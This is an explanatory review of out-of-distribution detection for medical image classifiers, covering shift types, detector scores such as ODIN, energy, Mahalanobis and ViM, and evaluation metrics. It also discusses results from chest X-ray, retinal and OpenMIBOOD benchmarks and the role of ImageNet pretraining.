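# Out-of-distribution detection in medical imaging with classifiers and density models, and the effect of ImageNet pretraining

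## What counts as out of distribution in a medical image, and how detectors are scored

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ from a model's training data, so that a person can check or discard the model's answer. In medical imaging, the model is usually a neural network that assigns diagnostic labels to images. OOD inputs range from a scan made on a scanner absent from the training data to a picture of the wrong part of the body. Images from the same distribution as the training images are in-distribution (ID).

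A lateral chest X-ray, taken from the side, is one such input for a model trained on frontal views. *FRODO* (Çallı, Murphy and colleagues, 2019) trained a network on 38,353 frontal chest X-rays to detect emphysema, a lung disease. For a lateral view or an X-ray of a leg, that network still computes a probability of emphysema, since it has no other output. A classifier with more classes has the same problem. Its last layer produces one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 100%, leaving none for an image that belongs to no class.

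Some chest X-ray classifiers estimate each disease separately, since a patient can have several, so the probabilities don't have to sum to one. All of them can then be low for an out-of-distribution image, but they are also low for a healthy chest. For this reason, Wollek, Willem and colleagues (2022), in *A knee cannot have lung disease*, added a "no finding" output to a fourteen-disease classifier. The title refers to an ordinary clerical error. Hospital staff label some images by hand, and when a patient has had several body parts X-rayed, someone may file the knee as the chest. If the hospital uses the classifier to decide which images a radiologist reads first, a confident false finding on a knee can delay the reading of an X-ray from a patient with a collapsed lung.

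### Kinds of shift

Hong, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, a survey of the field, take the in-distribution to be the joint distribution of images X and labels Y in the training data. It splits into two factors:

P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) · P(X)

In a covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y | X) stays the same, so the images look different but the training labels still apply. For example, pneumonia in a chest X-ray with unusually poor contrast is still labeled pneumonia. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) traces covariate shifts to differences in scanners, acquisition protocols and patient populations. In a semantic shift, the image shows something that none of the training labels describes, such as a rare disease.

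Near-OOD and far-OOD describe how closely an input resembles the training images, whatever the cause of the difference. For a classifier of pneumonia types, *Confidence-Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) treats chest X-rays with other findings as near-OOD. An abdominal scan or a photograph of a cat is far-OOD for a brain model. There is no fixed line between near and far. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark on everyday photographs, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) separated the two by image content for small datasets. For a dataset with a thousand classes, they sorted the OOD test sets by how poorly existing detectors performed on them, so near-OOD is harder by definition there.

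A change of imaging technique is hard to classify under these definitions. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) trained a classifier on brain MRI to separate people with Alzheimer's disease from cognitively normal people, then tested detectors on CT scans from the same collection. Each person's diagnosis stays the same, so under OpenOOD's rules the change is a covariate shift. But the classifier is likely to fail, because the loss of brain tissue that matters for the diagnosis is harder to see on CT. Gutbrod and colleagues therefore classed the CT scans as near-OOD, while they kept a switch between T1-weighted and T2-weighted MRI as a covariate shift. Their criterion is whether one can reasonably expect the classifier to become unreliable, which requires judging the model as well as the image.

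Hong and colleagues dealt with the same difficulty by adding a type of shift. They list seven things that can change between training and use. A new imaging modality or body region produces what they call a contextual shift, which makes any prediction meaningless. A new class of target produces a semantic shift. Changes in imaging view, image quality, acquisition protocol or patient cohort produce covariate shifts. Under this scheme, the lateral chest X-ray is a covariate shift, as is a blurred frontal one, although Çallı and colleagues wanted their detector to reject the lateral X-ray along with the legs and heads.

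These labels determine which detections count as correct. Zhang and colleagues count covariate-shifted images as ID because a blurry dog is still a dog. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) applied the same rule to COVID-19 X-rays. It counts images from two other sources, one of them Hannover Medical School, as ID, so a detector that flags them makes an error. Gutbrod and colleagues want detectors to flag such images, arguing that medical training data is often scarce and that a model that works on every scanner may be unattainable. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) adds that some covariate shifts make the classification task ill-posed even though the label set stays the same. It places covariate shifts on a continuum from harmless corruption to artefacts that invalidate the task, with no agreed boundary.

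Formal definitions do not settle what counts as OOD. Zhang and colleagues define a distribution as OOD if nearly all its probability lies in a region where the ID distribution has practically none. Read literally, this definition includes images from a scanner that leaves its own mark on every image, but their benchmark would count those images as ID.

### From an image to a detector score

A detector gives each image a numerical score and flags the image if the score passes a threshold. Here, a higher score means a more abnormal image unless stated otherwise, but many papers use the opposite sign. The score can come from the diagnostic classifier or from a separate model of the training images, such as a density model. A density model learns from the images without needing their diagnoses and assigns a probability density to each new image. The detector can then flag images with low density.

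With a detector built on the classifier, the hospital doesn't need a separate model. Most of these detectors are post-hoc, meaning they don't change the trained network's weights. They can use the probabilities, the logits z, or the features h, which are the values in the layer just before the logits.

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed the simplest confidence-based detector, the maximum softmax probability (MSP). For class j,

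p(j | x) = exp(zⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(zᵢ)

MSP(x) = maxⱼ p(j | x)

and a low maximum marks the image as suspect. The absolute value means little. A classifier of handwritten digits gave pure random noise an average top probability of 91%. The detector still caught much of that noise, because real digits usually received higher values. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, widened the gap with a method called ODIN. It divides the logits by a constant, the temperature, and alters the image very slightly in the direction that raises its top probability, which tends to help ID images more than OOD ones.

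The energy score of Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, works on the logits directly:

E(x) = −T · log Σᵢ exp(zᵢ / T)

The temperature T is usually 1. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, while the energy also depends on their level. In a two-class model, logits of 10 and 0 give a top probability of 99.995%, and so do logits of 2 and −8, but the energies are about −10 and −2. Training lowers the energy of ID images, so the image at −2 is more likely to be OOD. In a real example from Liu and colleagues, a photograph of the kind the network had trained on and an image of a house number had top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. The sign is easy to mix up, and *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, gives the same formula but wrongly assigns the lower energies to OOD inputs.

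Feature-based detectors start one layer earlier, where there is more to measure. A network may compress 512 features into ten logits, and any variation in the features that leaves those ten numbers unchanged is lost to every score above. The most direct feature-based score is a distance to known examples. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, scale each feature vector to length one, u = h / ‖h‖, and take the distance from the new image to its k-th nearest training image:

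kNN(x) = ‖u − u₍ₖ₎‖

The value of k was 50 for the ten-class photograph dataset and 200 for a hundred-class one. The method assumes nothing about the shape of the training data, but it must store a feature vector for every training image.

The Mahalanobis distance replaces the stored examples with a summary. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean feature vector μⱼ of each class and one covariance matrix S for all classes together. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class mean, with each direction rescaled by its spread:

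M(x) = minⱼ (h − μⱼ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − μⱼ)

Suppose a single class has two uncorrelated features, with mean zero and variances of 4 and 0.25. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both at a Euclidean distance of 2 from the mean, but their Mahalanobis scores are 2² / 4 = 1 and 2² / 0.25 = 16. The scores differ because the features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, so (2, 0) is one standard deviation from the mean and (0, 2) is four.

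With many features, the Mahalanobis score is the sum, over the principal directions, of the squared deviation in each direction divided by the variance in that direction (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2026, *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*). A deviation of a given size therefore raises the score most in directions where the training images vary least. Up to constants, the score is the negative log density of a Gaussian fitted to the features, so the detector is a small density model inside a classifier. The Gaussian assumption is open to question, because when Sun and colleagues ran a normality test on the features of each class in their own network, the test rejected it.

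Several detectors share the Mahalanobis name. Lee and colleagues also perturb the image, much as ODIN does, and take a weighted sum of the distances from several layers, with weights fitted on validation images. A later variant, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all training features regardless of class. Çallı and colleagues ignored the classes, measured the distance at five depths of their emphysema network, and found that the middle one worked best.

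The residual score keeps only the directions in which the training features vary least. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, find the main directions of variation in the training features, remove that part of the new image's feature vector, and measure the length of what is left:

r(x) = ‖R Rᵀ (h − o)‖

The columns of R are the low-variance directions, and o is a fixed origin that cancels the constant terms in the last layer. If the variance-4 direction in the example above is the main one and the origin is at zero, (2, 0) has a residual of 0 and (0, 2) has a residual of 2. The detector misses any abnormality that lies wholly along the main directions, such as a point at (100, 0), which has a residual of 0 although its Mahalanobis score is 2,500.

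Wang and colleagues combined the residual with the logits in virtual-logit matching, or ViM. They multiply the residual by a constant α, chosen so that on the training images it is on average as large as the top logit, and treat the product as the logit of an extra "OOD" class. The softmax probability of that class is the score. It ranks images in the same order as

α · r(x) − log Σᵢ exp(zᵢ)

which is the scaled residual plus the energy at T = 1. An image scores high if its features leave the usual subspace, if its logits are small, or both. The sum can also hurt: where the energy ranks images the wrong way round, it drags a good residual score down with it.

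### AUROC and FPR@95

To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD image gets a more abnormal score than a randomly chosen ID image. Suppose four ID images score 1, 2, 3 and 6, and four OOD images score 4, 5, 7 and 8. The OOD images with scores of 4 and 5 each outscore three ID images, and those with 7 and 8 each outscore all four, so 14 of the 16 pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 87.5%. A score unrelated to whether an image is OOD gives 50%. A value well below 50% means the detector tends to rate OOD images as more normal than ID ones.

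FPR@95 is the false positive rate at a single threshold, set so that the detector classifies 95% of the positive group correctly. Papers differ on which group is positive, and the choice changes the result. With four images in each group, reaching 95% means getting all four right. If ID images are positive, the detector must accept everything up to a score of 6, so it also accepts the OOD images at 4 and 5, and the FPR@95 is 50%. If OOD images are positive, it must flag everything from 4 upwards, which includes one of the four ID images, at 6, so the FPR@95 is 25%. The AUROC is 87.5% either way because, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, swapping the groups and reversing the sign of the score leaves it unchanged.

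Liang and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, Sun and colleagues and the original *OpenOOD* (2022) treat ID as the positive class, so their FPR@95 is the share of OOD images wrongly accepted as ID. Lee and colleagues report the complement, the share of OOD images detected at the same threshold. *OpenOOD v1.5* treats OOD as the positive class, which by the usual definition makes FPR@95 the share of ID images wrongly flagged as OOD. Gutbrod and colleagues also treat OOD as positive, but they set the threshold where 95% of ID images are correctly accepted as ID, as the older papers do.

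The two measures can rank detectors differently. Liu and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tested it on images of house numbers. Replacing the maximum softmax probability with the energy score lowered the share of house numbers wrongly accepted as in-distribution from 48.49% to 35.59%, but it also lowered the AUROC from 91.89% to 90.96%. The energy score was better near the chosen threshold but slightly worse across all thresholds.

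The choice of OOD images matters even more. In Sun and colleagues' comparison, also on CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis detector missed 9.24% of house numbers, while nearest neighbours missed 27.97%. On photographs of places, the Mahalanobis detector did worse, missing 83.50% against 47.84% for nearest neighbours. Tuning also matters. At a threshold that accepted 95% of ID images, Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector caught 96.42% of house numbers with the perturbation and the combination of layers, and 54.51% without them. Liang and colleagues tuned ODIN's temperature and perturbation for each OOD dataset using 1,000 held-out images from that dataset. A hospital cannot do this if it does not know which unsuitable images will arrive. It can still set a threshold from ID images alone, as Liu and colleagues and Sun and colleagues do, but the detector will then flag about 5% of ordinary images.

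The number of false alarms for each unsuitable image found depends on how rare those images are, which AUROC and FPR@95 don't take into account. If ten of 10,000 X-rays show the wrong body part, a detector that catches 95% of those ten and flags 5% of the rest will find nine or ten of them and raise about 500 false alarms. A third measure, the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPR), does reflect the proportions of the two groups, so it depends on the make-up of the test set and on which group is treated as positive.

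A detector can also reach a high AUROC by picking up differences other than the ones being tested. Çallı and colleagues tested their emphysema network against 14,821 unsuitable X-rays: lateral views, other body parts, and frontal images that were very noisy or missed much of the lungs. Their Mahalanobis detector reached an AUROC of 0.99, against 0.80 for the maximum probability. Lateral views were the hardest to flag, with 90% caught. The ID images came from a public collection and the unsuitable ones from the authors' own institution, so some of the separation may reflect the source of the images, as the authors acknowledge.

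### Pretraining, fine-tuning and frozen features

Medical datasets are often small, so researchers seldom train a network from scratch, meaning from random weights. They usually start with a network pretrained on a large general dataset, most often ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs from the web. Its common version, ImageNet-1K, has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes. Wollek and colleagues, for example, took a network with ImageNet weights, replaced its last layer with one that had 15 outputs for chest X-rays, and continued training on the X-rays. Continued training that updates the pretrained weights is called fine-tuning. The alternative is to freeze those weights, which preserves the features learned from photographs, and train only a new last layer or fit a detector on top.

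Every score above is computed from the features or from the logits derived from them, so a change in pretraining can change a detector's scores even when its formula stays the same. Janiak and colleagues measured this effect on photographs, with ImageNet-1K as the in-distribution data. For one type of network, prior training on the larger ImageNet-21K lowered the average FPR@95 of ViM from 53.0% to 36.1%, but lowered that of the maximum softmax probability only from 56.5% to 53.7%. Pretraining also makes it less clear which images count as in distribution. Wollek and colleagues treat ImageNet photographs as OOD for their chest X-ray classifier, although the network learned its first features from them. They define ID by the medical task, as studies of pretrained medical classifiers generally do.

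## The 2020 benchmark on X-rays, retinal photographs and tissue slides, and its chest X-ray successors

Before 2020, researchers had tested OOD detectors mostly on small photographs, and hospitals had little evidence for choosing among them. *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) was the first broad comparison on medical images. It compared autoencoders with detectors built on a diagnostic classifier. Autoencoders are networks that compress an image into a short code and rebuild the image from that code. An autoencoder trained only on ID images should rebuild other images badly, so its reconstruction error can serve as a detector score.

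### Three use cases and a three-step test

Cao and colleagues sorted unsuitable inputs into three use cases by the type of mistake involved. The first is an unrelated input, such as a wrist X-ray sent to a chest X-ray model. The second is a wrongly prepared input, which is the right kind of image but is blurry, has poor contrast, shows the wrong view or comes from a changed acquisition protocol. The third is an unseen condition, a properly taken image of a disease that the training data lacks. Unseen conditions are semantic shifts. Most wrongly prepared inputs are covariate shifts, and a detector in this benchmark gets credit for flagging them.

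The benchmark has four ID datasets, each with its own classifier and its own OOD images:

| ID images | Classifier's task | Unrelated input | Wrongly prepared input | Unseen condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal chest X-rays (NIH collection) | Ten findings | General images, bone X-rays | Lateral, children's and front-to-back views | Enlarged heart, nodule, mass, pneumothorax |
| Lateral chest X-rays (PadChest collection) | The same ten findings | General images, bone X-rays | Frontal and children's views | The same four conditions |
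| Retinal photographs | Diabetic retinopathy or healthy | General images | Poor-quality and outlier images | Images from a glaucoma collection |
| Lymph node tissue | Cancer or no cancer | General images, blood cells | Tissue from other organs | None available |

The general images include handwritten digits, letters, clothes, everyday photographs and white noise.

In each experiment, Cao and colleagues trained the classifier, and any autoencoder, on ID images alone. They then tuned the detector on a mixture of ID and OOD images, for example by choosing the threshold that best separated the two, and tested it on new ID images and on OOD datasets not used for tuning. For the frontal chest X-rays, they had 14 groups of unrelated images. They drew three at random for tuning and tested on the other eleven. For the other two use cases, they tuned on one group and tested on the rest, so a detector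 tuned on lung nodules had to flag pneumothorax, which is air around a collapsed lung. They ran ten trials with fresh draws and used equal numbers of ID and OOD images, so guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018) had introduced this separation of tuning outliers from test outliers in *Does Your Model Know the Digit 6 Is Not a Cat?*, and their results show why it matters. They trained a network to tell one image dataset from another. It was almost perfect on new images from the same two datasets, but its average accuracy fell to 68% when the outliers came from a third. Hospitals face the same problem, since nobody can collect every kind of wrong image in advance.

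On the classifier side, Cao and colleagues tested the maximum softmax probability, ODIN, the Mahalanobis distance, nearest neighbours in feature space and a support vector machine fitted to the logits. They also tested a simple binary classifier. It is a logistic regression on the penultimate features h, with weights w and an offset b:

p(OOD | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Tuning chooses w and b so that this probability is high for the sample OOD images and low for the ID images. The autoencoders were plain, variational or adversarially trained. The benchmark also included nearest neighbours among raw pixels as a baseline that needed no network.

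### Wrong images are easier to flag than new diseases

Many detectors identified unrelated and wrongly prepared inputs adequately on both kinds of chest X-ray and on the retinal photographs. On the held-out chest diseases, none did significantly better than chance across the repeated trials. When Cao and colleagues plotted the autoencoder's codes in two dimensions, the unrelated and wrongly prepared images formed separate groups, while images of the held-out diseases were mixed in with the ID images.

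Part of the contrast could come from the source of the images. The frontal classifier was trained on the NIH collection and its wrongly prepared inputs came from PadChest, so a detector could succeed by telling the collections apart. The held-out diseases came from the same collection as the ID images, so detectors couldn't use this clue. But the source can't explain all of the contrast, because many detectors also flagged the wrong views for the lateral classifier, where both the ID images and the wrong views came from PadChest. A different view changes the whole image rather than the small patch that a nodule affects.

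The small patch is a particular problem for the autoencoders, because Cao and colleagues shrank every image to 64 × 64 pixels to save computing time. If a chest X-ray covers about 40 centimetres, each pixel covers about 6 millimetres, and a one-centimetre nodule is less than two pixels wide. The autoencoders were also at a disadvantage because nearly all of them started from random weights, while the classifier, a standard image network called DenseNet-121, started from ImageNet weights and was fine-tuned on each medical task. The best three detectors based on the classifier were more accurate than every autoencoder-based method, except on retinal photographs. We can't tell from this comparison how much the type of detector, pretraining and image size each contributed.

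The binary classifier had the best average accuracy and the best average area under the precision–recall curve, and Cao and colleagues recommended it as the default for medical images. However, its logistic regression needs sample OOD images as well as ID images to find w, whereas the maximum softmax probability can be used without OOD samples. Cao and colleagues suspected that the classifier did best because it was tuned on three OOD datasets instead of one, and more variety gives a more stable boundary. When they added tuning datasets for unrelated chest inputs, the gap between the four best detectors closed quickly.

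Tuning also affects the simpler detectors, because accuracy depends on the threshold as well as the ranking of images. A threshold tuned on white noise and handwritten digits may be so far above the scores of chest X-rays that the detector accepts a wrist X-ray as in-distribution, even if it scores the wrist as more abnormal than any chest.

Cao and colleagues describe their ranking as almost the opposite of Shafaei and colleagues' ranking on photographs and other general images, although the two groups used the same code for the methods they shared. On larger photographs, Shafaei and colleagues found ODIN consistently best, with average accuracies for all methods between about 60% and 78%. A density model of the pixels sometimes did worse than guessing. Cao and colleagues searched the settings of every method extensively and attributed the reversal to the data and tasks. Another reason is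 that the binary classifier was built differently. In the earlier benchmark it was a whole network trained on pixels against a single outlier dataset, so it had millions of weights with which to memorise the difference between two collections. The medical version used only features that the diagnostic network had already learned, and for unrelated inputs it was trained against three outlier datasets. The two results are compatible if a small classifier on existing features generalises better than a large one on pixels.

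### Confidence scores on small photographs and on chest X-rays

Berger, Paschali and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared chest X-rays with photographs more directly by running the same detectors on both. Their term "confidence-based" includes the Mahalanobis distance as well as scores from the output probabilities. None of the detectors was trained on OOD images.

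For the photographs, they trained a network on CIFAR-10 and used house numbers as the OOD images. For the chest X-rays, they used subsets of CheXpert, a large labelled collection. They trained one network to distinguish an enlarged heart from a pneumothorax, and used X-rays showing fractures as the OOD images. They trained another to distinguish lung opacity from pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs, and used X-rays showing fractures or pneumonia as the OOD images. No image had both an ID and an OOD label. All the OOD chest X-rays are unseen conditions in the sense of Cao and colleagues.

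The AUROCs below, in percent, are averages over three training runs:

| Detector | CIFAR-10 against house numbers | Enlarged heart or pneumothorax against fracture | Opacity or effusion against fracture and pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 93.9 | 67.8 | 45.8 |
| Deep ensemble | 96.0 | 70.4 | 44.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 98.4 | 58.0 | 52.6 |
| ODIN | 96.4 | 84.1 | 86.2 |
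| ODIN, perturbation only | 96.8 | 84.1 | 86.5 |
| ODIN, temperature only | 95.1 | 67.8 | 44.4 |

A deep ensemble trains several networks from different random starts and averages their probabilities. On the opacity task it did slightly worse than a single network, although researchers often considered it the most reliable choice. The Mahalanobis distance ranked first on photographs but last among the complete methods on the fracture task. ODIN was the only method that performed well on all three.

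On the opacity task, the maximum softmax probability scored below 50%, so the network tended to be more confident about the unseen conditions than about the findings it was trained on. The classifier was weak, with an accuracy of 75.8% on ID images, compared with 88.8% for the enlarged-heart network and 95.2% for the photographs. Low confidence is a poor sign that an image is OOD when the classifier is also unsure about many ID images. The labels make detection harder too, because pneumonia usually appears on an X-ray as an opacity in the lung. A confident answer of "lung opacity" is therefore not plainly wrong, but the test counts it as a failure to detect.

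Berger and colleagues first suspected that the number of dimensions caused the Mahalanobis result. They had computed the distance on the activations of the last hidden layer, which had 40,960 values in the photograph network and 401,408 in the chest X-ray network. To test the idea, they pooled neighbouring values in the chest network until 25,088 remained, fewer than in the photograph network. The AUROC on the fracture task dropped from 60.2% in the run they used for this test to between 54.5% and 56.1%.

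A two-dimensional plot of the activations suggested a different cause. In the photograph network, each class formed a clear cluster, and the house-number images lay apart from them. In the chest X-ray network, the two ID classes were less distinct, and the fracture images overlapped with both. The Mahalanobis distance is little help in detecting an OOD image whose features fall among those of ID images. Such plots depend on how the method reduces thousands of dimensions to two, so this one supports the explanation but doesn't prove it.

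The choice of layer may also have contributed. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, added synthetic artefacts to images and found that the best layer for the Mahalanobis distance changed with the artefact. They confirmed this on CheXpert, using pacemakers and patients of a sex not seen in training as OOD cases. Çallı and colleagues had found that the middle of their emphysema network worked best, but on this evidence no single layer is best for every kind of OOD input.

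ODIN's advantage came entirely from its small change to the image. The temperature could hardly have helped on the chest X-rays, for a reason that follows from the formula. With two classes, the top probability is

MSP(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−|z₁ − z₂| / T))

A larger gap between the logits gives a larger probability at every temperature T, so changing T cannot reorder the images or affect AUROC, which depends only on their order. The small difference on the opacity task must have another source, such as rounding of probabilities very close to 100%. The perturbation does change the order. Berger and colleagues' plots show that it moved the two ID classes further apart, although some fractures still overlapped with the pneumothorax images.

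Temperature still matters when a hospital has to choose a threshold. After the perturbation, at the training temperature of 1, the enlarged-heart network gave its predicted class a probability close to 1 for every image, so ID and OOD images differed only within a very narrow band. At the temperature of 1,000 that Liang and colleagues used, the probabilities were far too low for the network's actual accuracy. A temperature of 5 made the probabilities roughly match the accuracy and spread the scores out. The AUROC was the same at all three temperatures.

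These ODIN results seem to conflict with those of Cao and colleagues, who also tested ODIN on unseen chest conditions and found nothing better than chance. But Cao and colleagues measured accuracy at a threshold tuned on another disease, while Berger and colleagues measured AUROC. One classifier predicted ten findings and the other predicted two. The OOD conditions also differed, and a patient with a broken rib may have been X-rayed in a different position or with different equipment from a patient with an enlarged heart. An AUROC of 84% for fractures therefore doesn't establish that ODIN recognises new diseases in general. *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026) withholds the labels of six chest findings and describes recognising them as substantially harder than ordinary classification, though its models must name the findings rather than only flag them.

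### Knees, hands and photographs as negative examples

Images of the wrong body part are easier to detect, and they are common. In *Out-of-distribution detection with in-distribution voting*, the journal version of the knee study, Wollek, Willem and colleagues (2023) note that when another group built a public chest X-ray collection, wrong tags in the image files caused many of the outliers, which showed other body parts. They fine-tuned CheXnet, a DenseNet-121 classifier that some researchers had reported to match radiologists, on 78,468 chest X-rays from the NIH collection. They then tested it with OOD images from three public sets: IRMA, a varied collection from which they removed the chest images; MURA, which contains images of arm and shoulder bones; and Bone Age, which contains images of children's hands.

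Without a detector, CheXnet accepted all of these images as chest X-rays and, according to Wollek and colleagues, assigned lung disease to them. They report an AUROC of 50% for this setup, which had no rule for rejecting images. Using the largest logit as a score raised the AUROC to between 67.5% and 78.6%, so the network's outputs did contain some information about whether an image was a chest X-ray.

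Their own method, in-distribution voting, changes both the training and the way the hospital reads the outputs:

1. During fine-tuning, the developers mix OOD images in with the chest X-rays. A chest X-ray has a target of 1 for each finding it shows, or for "no finding" if it shows none. An OOD image has a target of 0 for all fifteen outputs.
2. On validation images of both kinds, they choose an ID threshold for each output.
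3. For a new image, the network computes fifteen probabilities. Each output whose probability exceeds its ID threshold votes that the image is a chest X-ray. One vote is enough to accept the image, and the system rejects it only if there are none.
4. For an accepted image, a separate set of thresholds decides which findings to report.

If the ID threshold for pneumothorax is 20% and the reporting threshold is 50%, an X-ray with a pneumothorax probability of 35% counts as a chest X-ray, but the system doesn't report a pneumothorax. A healthy chest X-ray is accepted through the "no finding" output. In their experiments, Wollek and colleagues reported AUROCs instead of fixing the thresholds.

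They trained versions with different outlier images and compared them with detectors that had seen only chest X-rays. The AUROCs are again in percent:

| Detector | Outlier images in training | IRMA | MURA | Bone Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | None | 67.5 | 71.6 | 78.6 |
| Mahalanobis distance | None | 97.3 | 98.5 | 98.8 |
| In-distribution voting | 3,088 ImageNet photographs | 93.8 | 89.8 | 90.3 |
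| In-distribution voting | 3,088 IRMA X-rays | 99.8 | 99.6 | 100 |
| In-distribution voting | 1,544 of each | 99.8 | 99.9 | 100 |

Every version of CheXnet started from weights pretrained on ImageNet. In-distribution voting also used ImageNet photographs during fine-tuning, as negative examples with all-zero targets. The table shows the effect of using the photographs as outlier data, but it can't show the effect of pretraining because no version started from random weights.

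Using a few thousand photographs as outlier data worked much better than the maximum logit, even though radiology departments don't expect to receive such images. Wollek and colleagues see photographs as a substitute when developers have no X-rays of other body parts. Training with the same number of X-rays from IRMA worked better still, giving almost perfect separation, including on MURA and Bone Age, which the network had not seen. The Mahalanobis distance also beat the photographs, without using any outlier images. It may have succeeded here and failed on fractures because a hand X-ray lies far from every chest X-ray in feature space, while a chest X-ray with a broken rib does not.

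The variety of the outlier images used in training mattered as well as their realism. Training on all 8,179 hand X-rays in the Bone Age training split gave an AUROC of 100% on other children's hands but only 71% on IRMA's mixture of body parts, because the network had learned to reject hands rather than non-chest images in general. Training on 3,088 photographs worked better on that mixture than training on the hand X-rays.

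Increasing the number of photographs to 217,818 raised the detection AUROCs further, to between 97% and 100%, but lowered the average AUROC for diagnosing the chest findings from 83.0% to 80.2%. For hernia, the AUROC fell from 91.3% to 82.1%. In the versions trained with 3,088 outlier images, the average stayed between 82.4% and 83.3%. The paper's conclusion that outlier training does not harm diagnosis therefore holds for small outlier sets, but not for the set of 217,818, which is almost three times the size of the chest X-ray training set. Researchers still train on outlier images. In *MARVEL*, Anudeep and Sundaresan (2026) give their network a separate component that learns only to tell auxiliary outliers from ID images, and they test it on retinal, skin and tissue images.

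All the ID images in the CheXnet experiments came from one collection, so the network could have learned to recognise that collection as well as the chest. Wollek and colleagues removed nearly 5,000 chest X-rays from IRMA but did not score them, which would have shown whether the detector accepts chests from another source. They also did not test unseen lung diseases. Training a network to tell chest X-rays from photographs and bone X-rays is little help when the unfamiliar image is also a chest X-ray.

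## OpenMIBOOD: 24 detectors on tissue, surgery and brain images

Gutbrod and colleagues ran 24 post-hoc detectors on 14 public datasets for OpenMIBOOD, whereas the chest X-ray studies compared a few detectors on one type of image. The datasets form three benchmarks, each named after its in-distribution data: MIDOG (microscope images of tumour tissue), PhaKIR (video frames from gallbladder operations) and OASIS-3 (brain scans).

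### Three classifiers and 25 shifted test sets

Each benchmark has one classifier, with separate test sets for covariate shift, near-OOD and far-OOD:

| | MIDOG | PhaKIR | OASIS-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID images | Breast cancer tissue from one scanner | Smoke-free frames from one hospital | T1-weighted brain MRI |
| Classifier's task | Dividing cell, lookalike or neither | One of six instruments, or none | Alzheimer's disease or cognitively normal |
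| Covariate shift | Breast cancer tissue from two other scanners | Medium smoke, heavy smoke | T2-weighted MRI, a withheld scanner |
| Near-OOD | Six other tumour types, from people or dogs | Other instruments in gallbladder, bowel and pig kidney surgery | Strokes, brain tumours, CT scans |
| Far-OOD | Cervical cells and breast cells with other stains | Bowel polyps, cataract surgery | MRI of the heart and of the abdomen |

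The MIDOG classifier receives crops of 50 × 50 pixels. Pathologists had marked the dividing cells and the lookalikes, and Gutbrod and colleagues made crops for the third class by moving each marked window 100 pixels to the right. The smoke in PhaKIR comes from the surgeon coagulating tissue. One of its near-OOD sets, Cholec80, shows the same operation as the training videos, so Gutbrod and colleagues removed every instrument that the classifier had been trained on.

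The tissue and surgery classifiers started from ImageNet-1K weights. The brain classifier uses an architecture designed for video and started from weights trained on Kinetics-400, a collection of clips of human actions. Gutbrod and colleagues then fine-tuned every layer of all three. They didn't train any version from scratch or with frozen weights, so the benchmark can't show what pretraining contributed. Later work has tried frozen features on the same MIDOG splits.

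OpenMIBOOD trained each classifier with a single random seed. It tuned detector settings, such as k in nearest neighbours, on held-out images from the near-OOD datasets, so the near-OOD results for the tuned detectors may be optimistic.

### Results and the spread behind the averages

The table gives near-OOD AUROCs in percent for eight of the detectors. MDS is Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector applied only to the last features, MDSEns is their version that uses several layers, and SCALE rescales the features before computing the energy score. For the last column, Gutbrod and colleagues ran the same detectors on OpenOOD's ImageNet benchmark.

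| Detector | MIDOG | PhaKIR | OASIS-3 | Medical average | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDSEns | 91.8 | 97.1 | 99.5 | 96.1 | 54.5 |
| ViM | 62.7 | 81.1 | 98.4 | 80.7 | 72.1 |
| Residual | 65.8 | 77.0 | 96.7 | 79.8 | 48.4 |
| MDS | 63.2 | 76.5 | 96.2 | 78.6 | 55.4 |
| Nearest neighbours | 61.6 | 55.4 | 97.7 | 71.6 | 71.1 |
| SCALE | 55.7 | 39.0 | 84.3 | 59.7 | 81.4 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 55.9 | 50.2 | 53.5 | 53.2 | 76.0 |
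| Energy | 56.9 | 40.2 | 49.4 | 48.8 | 76.4 |

On the medical images, the maximum softmax probability is barely better than guessing, and the energy score is slightly worse. The average FPR@95 is 12.0% for MDSEns, 48.8% for ViM and 91.7% for the maximum softmax probability. OpenMIBOOD describes FPR@95 as the error rate when 95% of ID images are classified correctly. However, its values for single datasets are multiples of 1/251, 1/427 or 1/181, and the three benchmarks have 251, 427 and 181 ID test images. The figures must therefore be the share of ID images wrongly flagged at a threshold that catches 95% of the OOD images. To catch 95% of near-OOD images with the maximum softmax probability, a hospital would also have to flag about nine in ten of its ordinary images.

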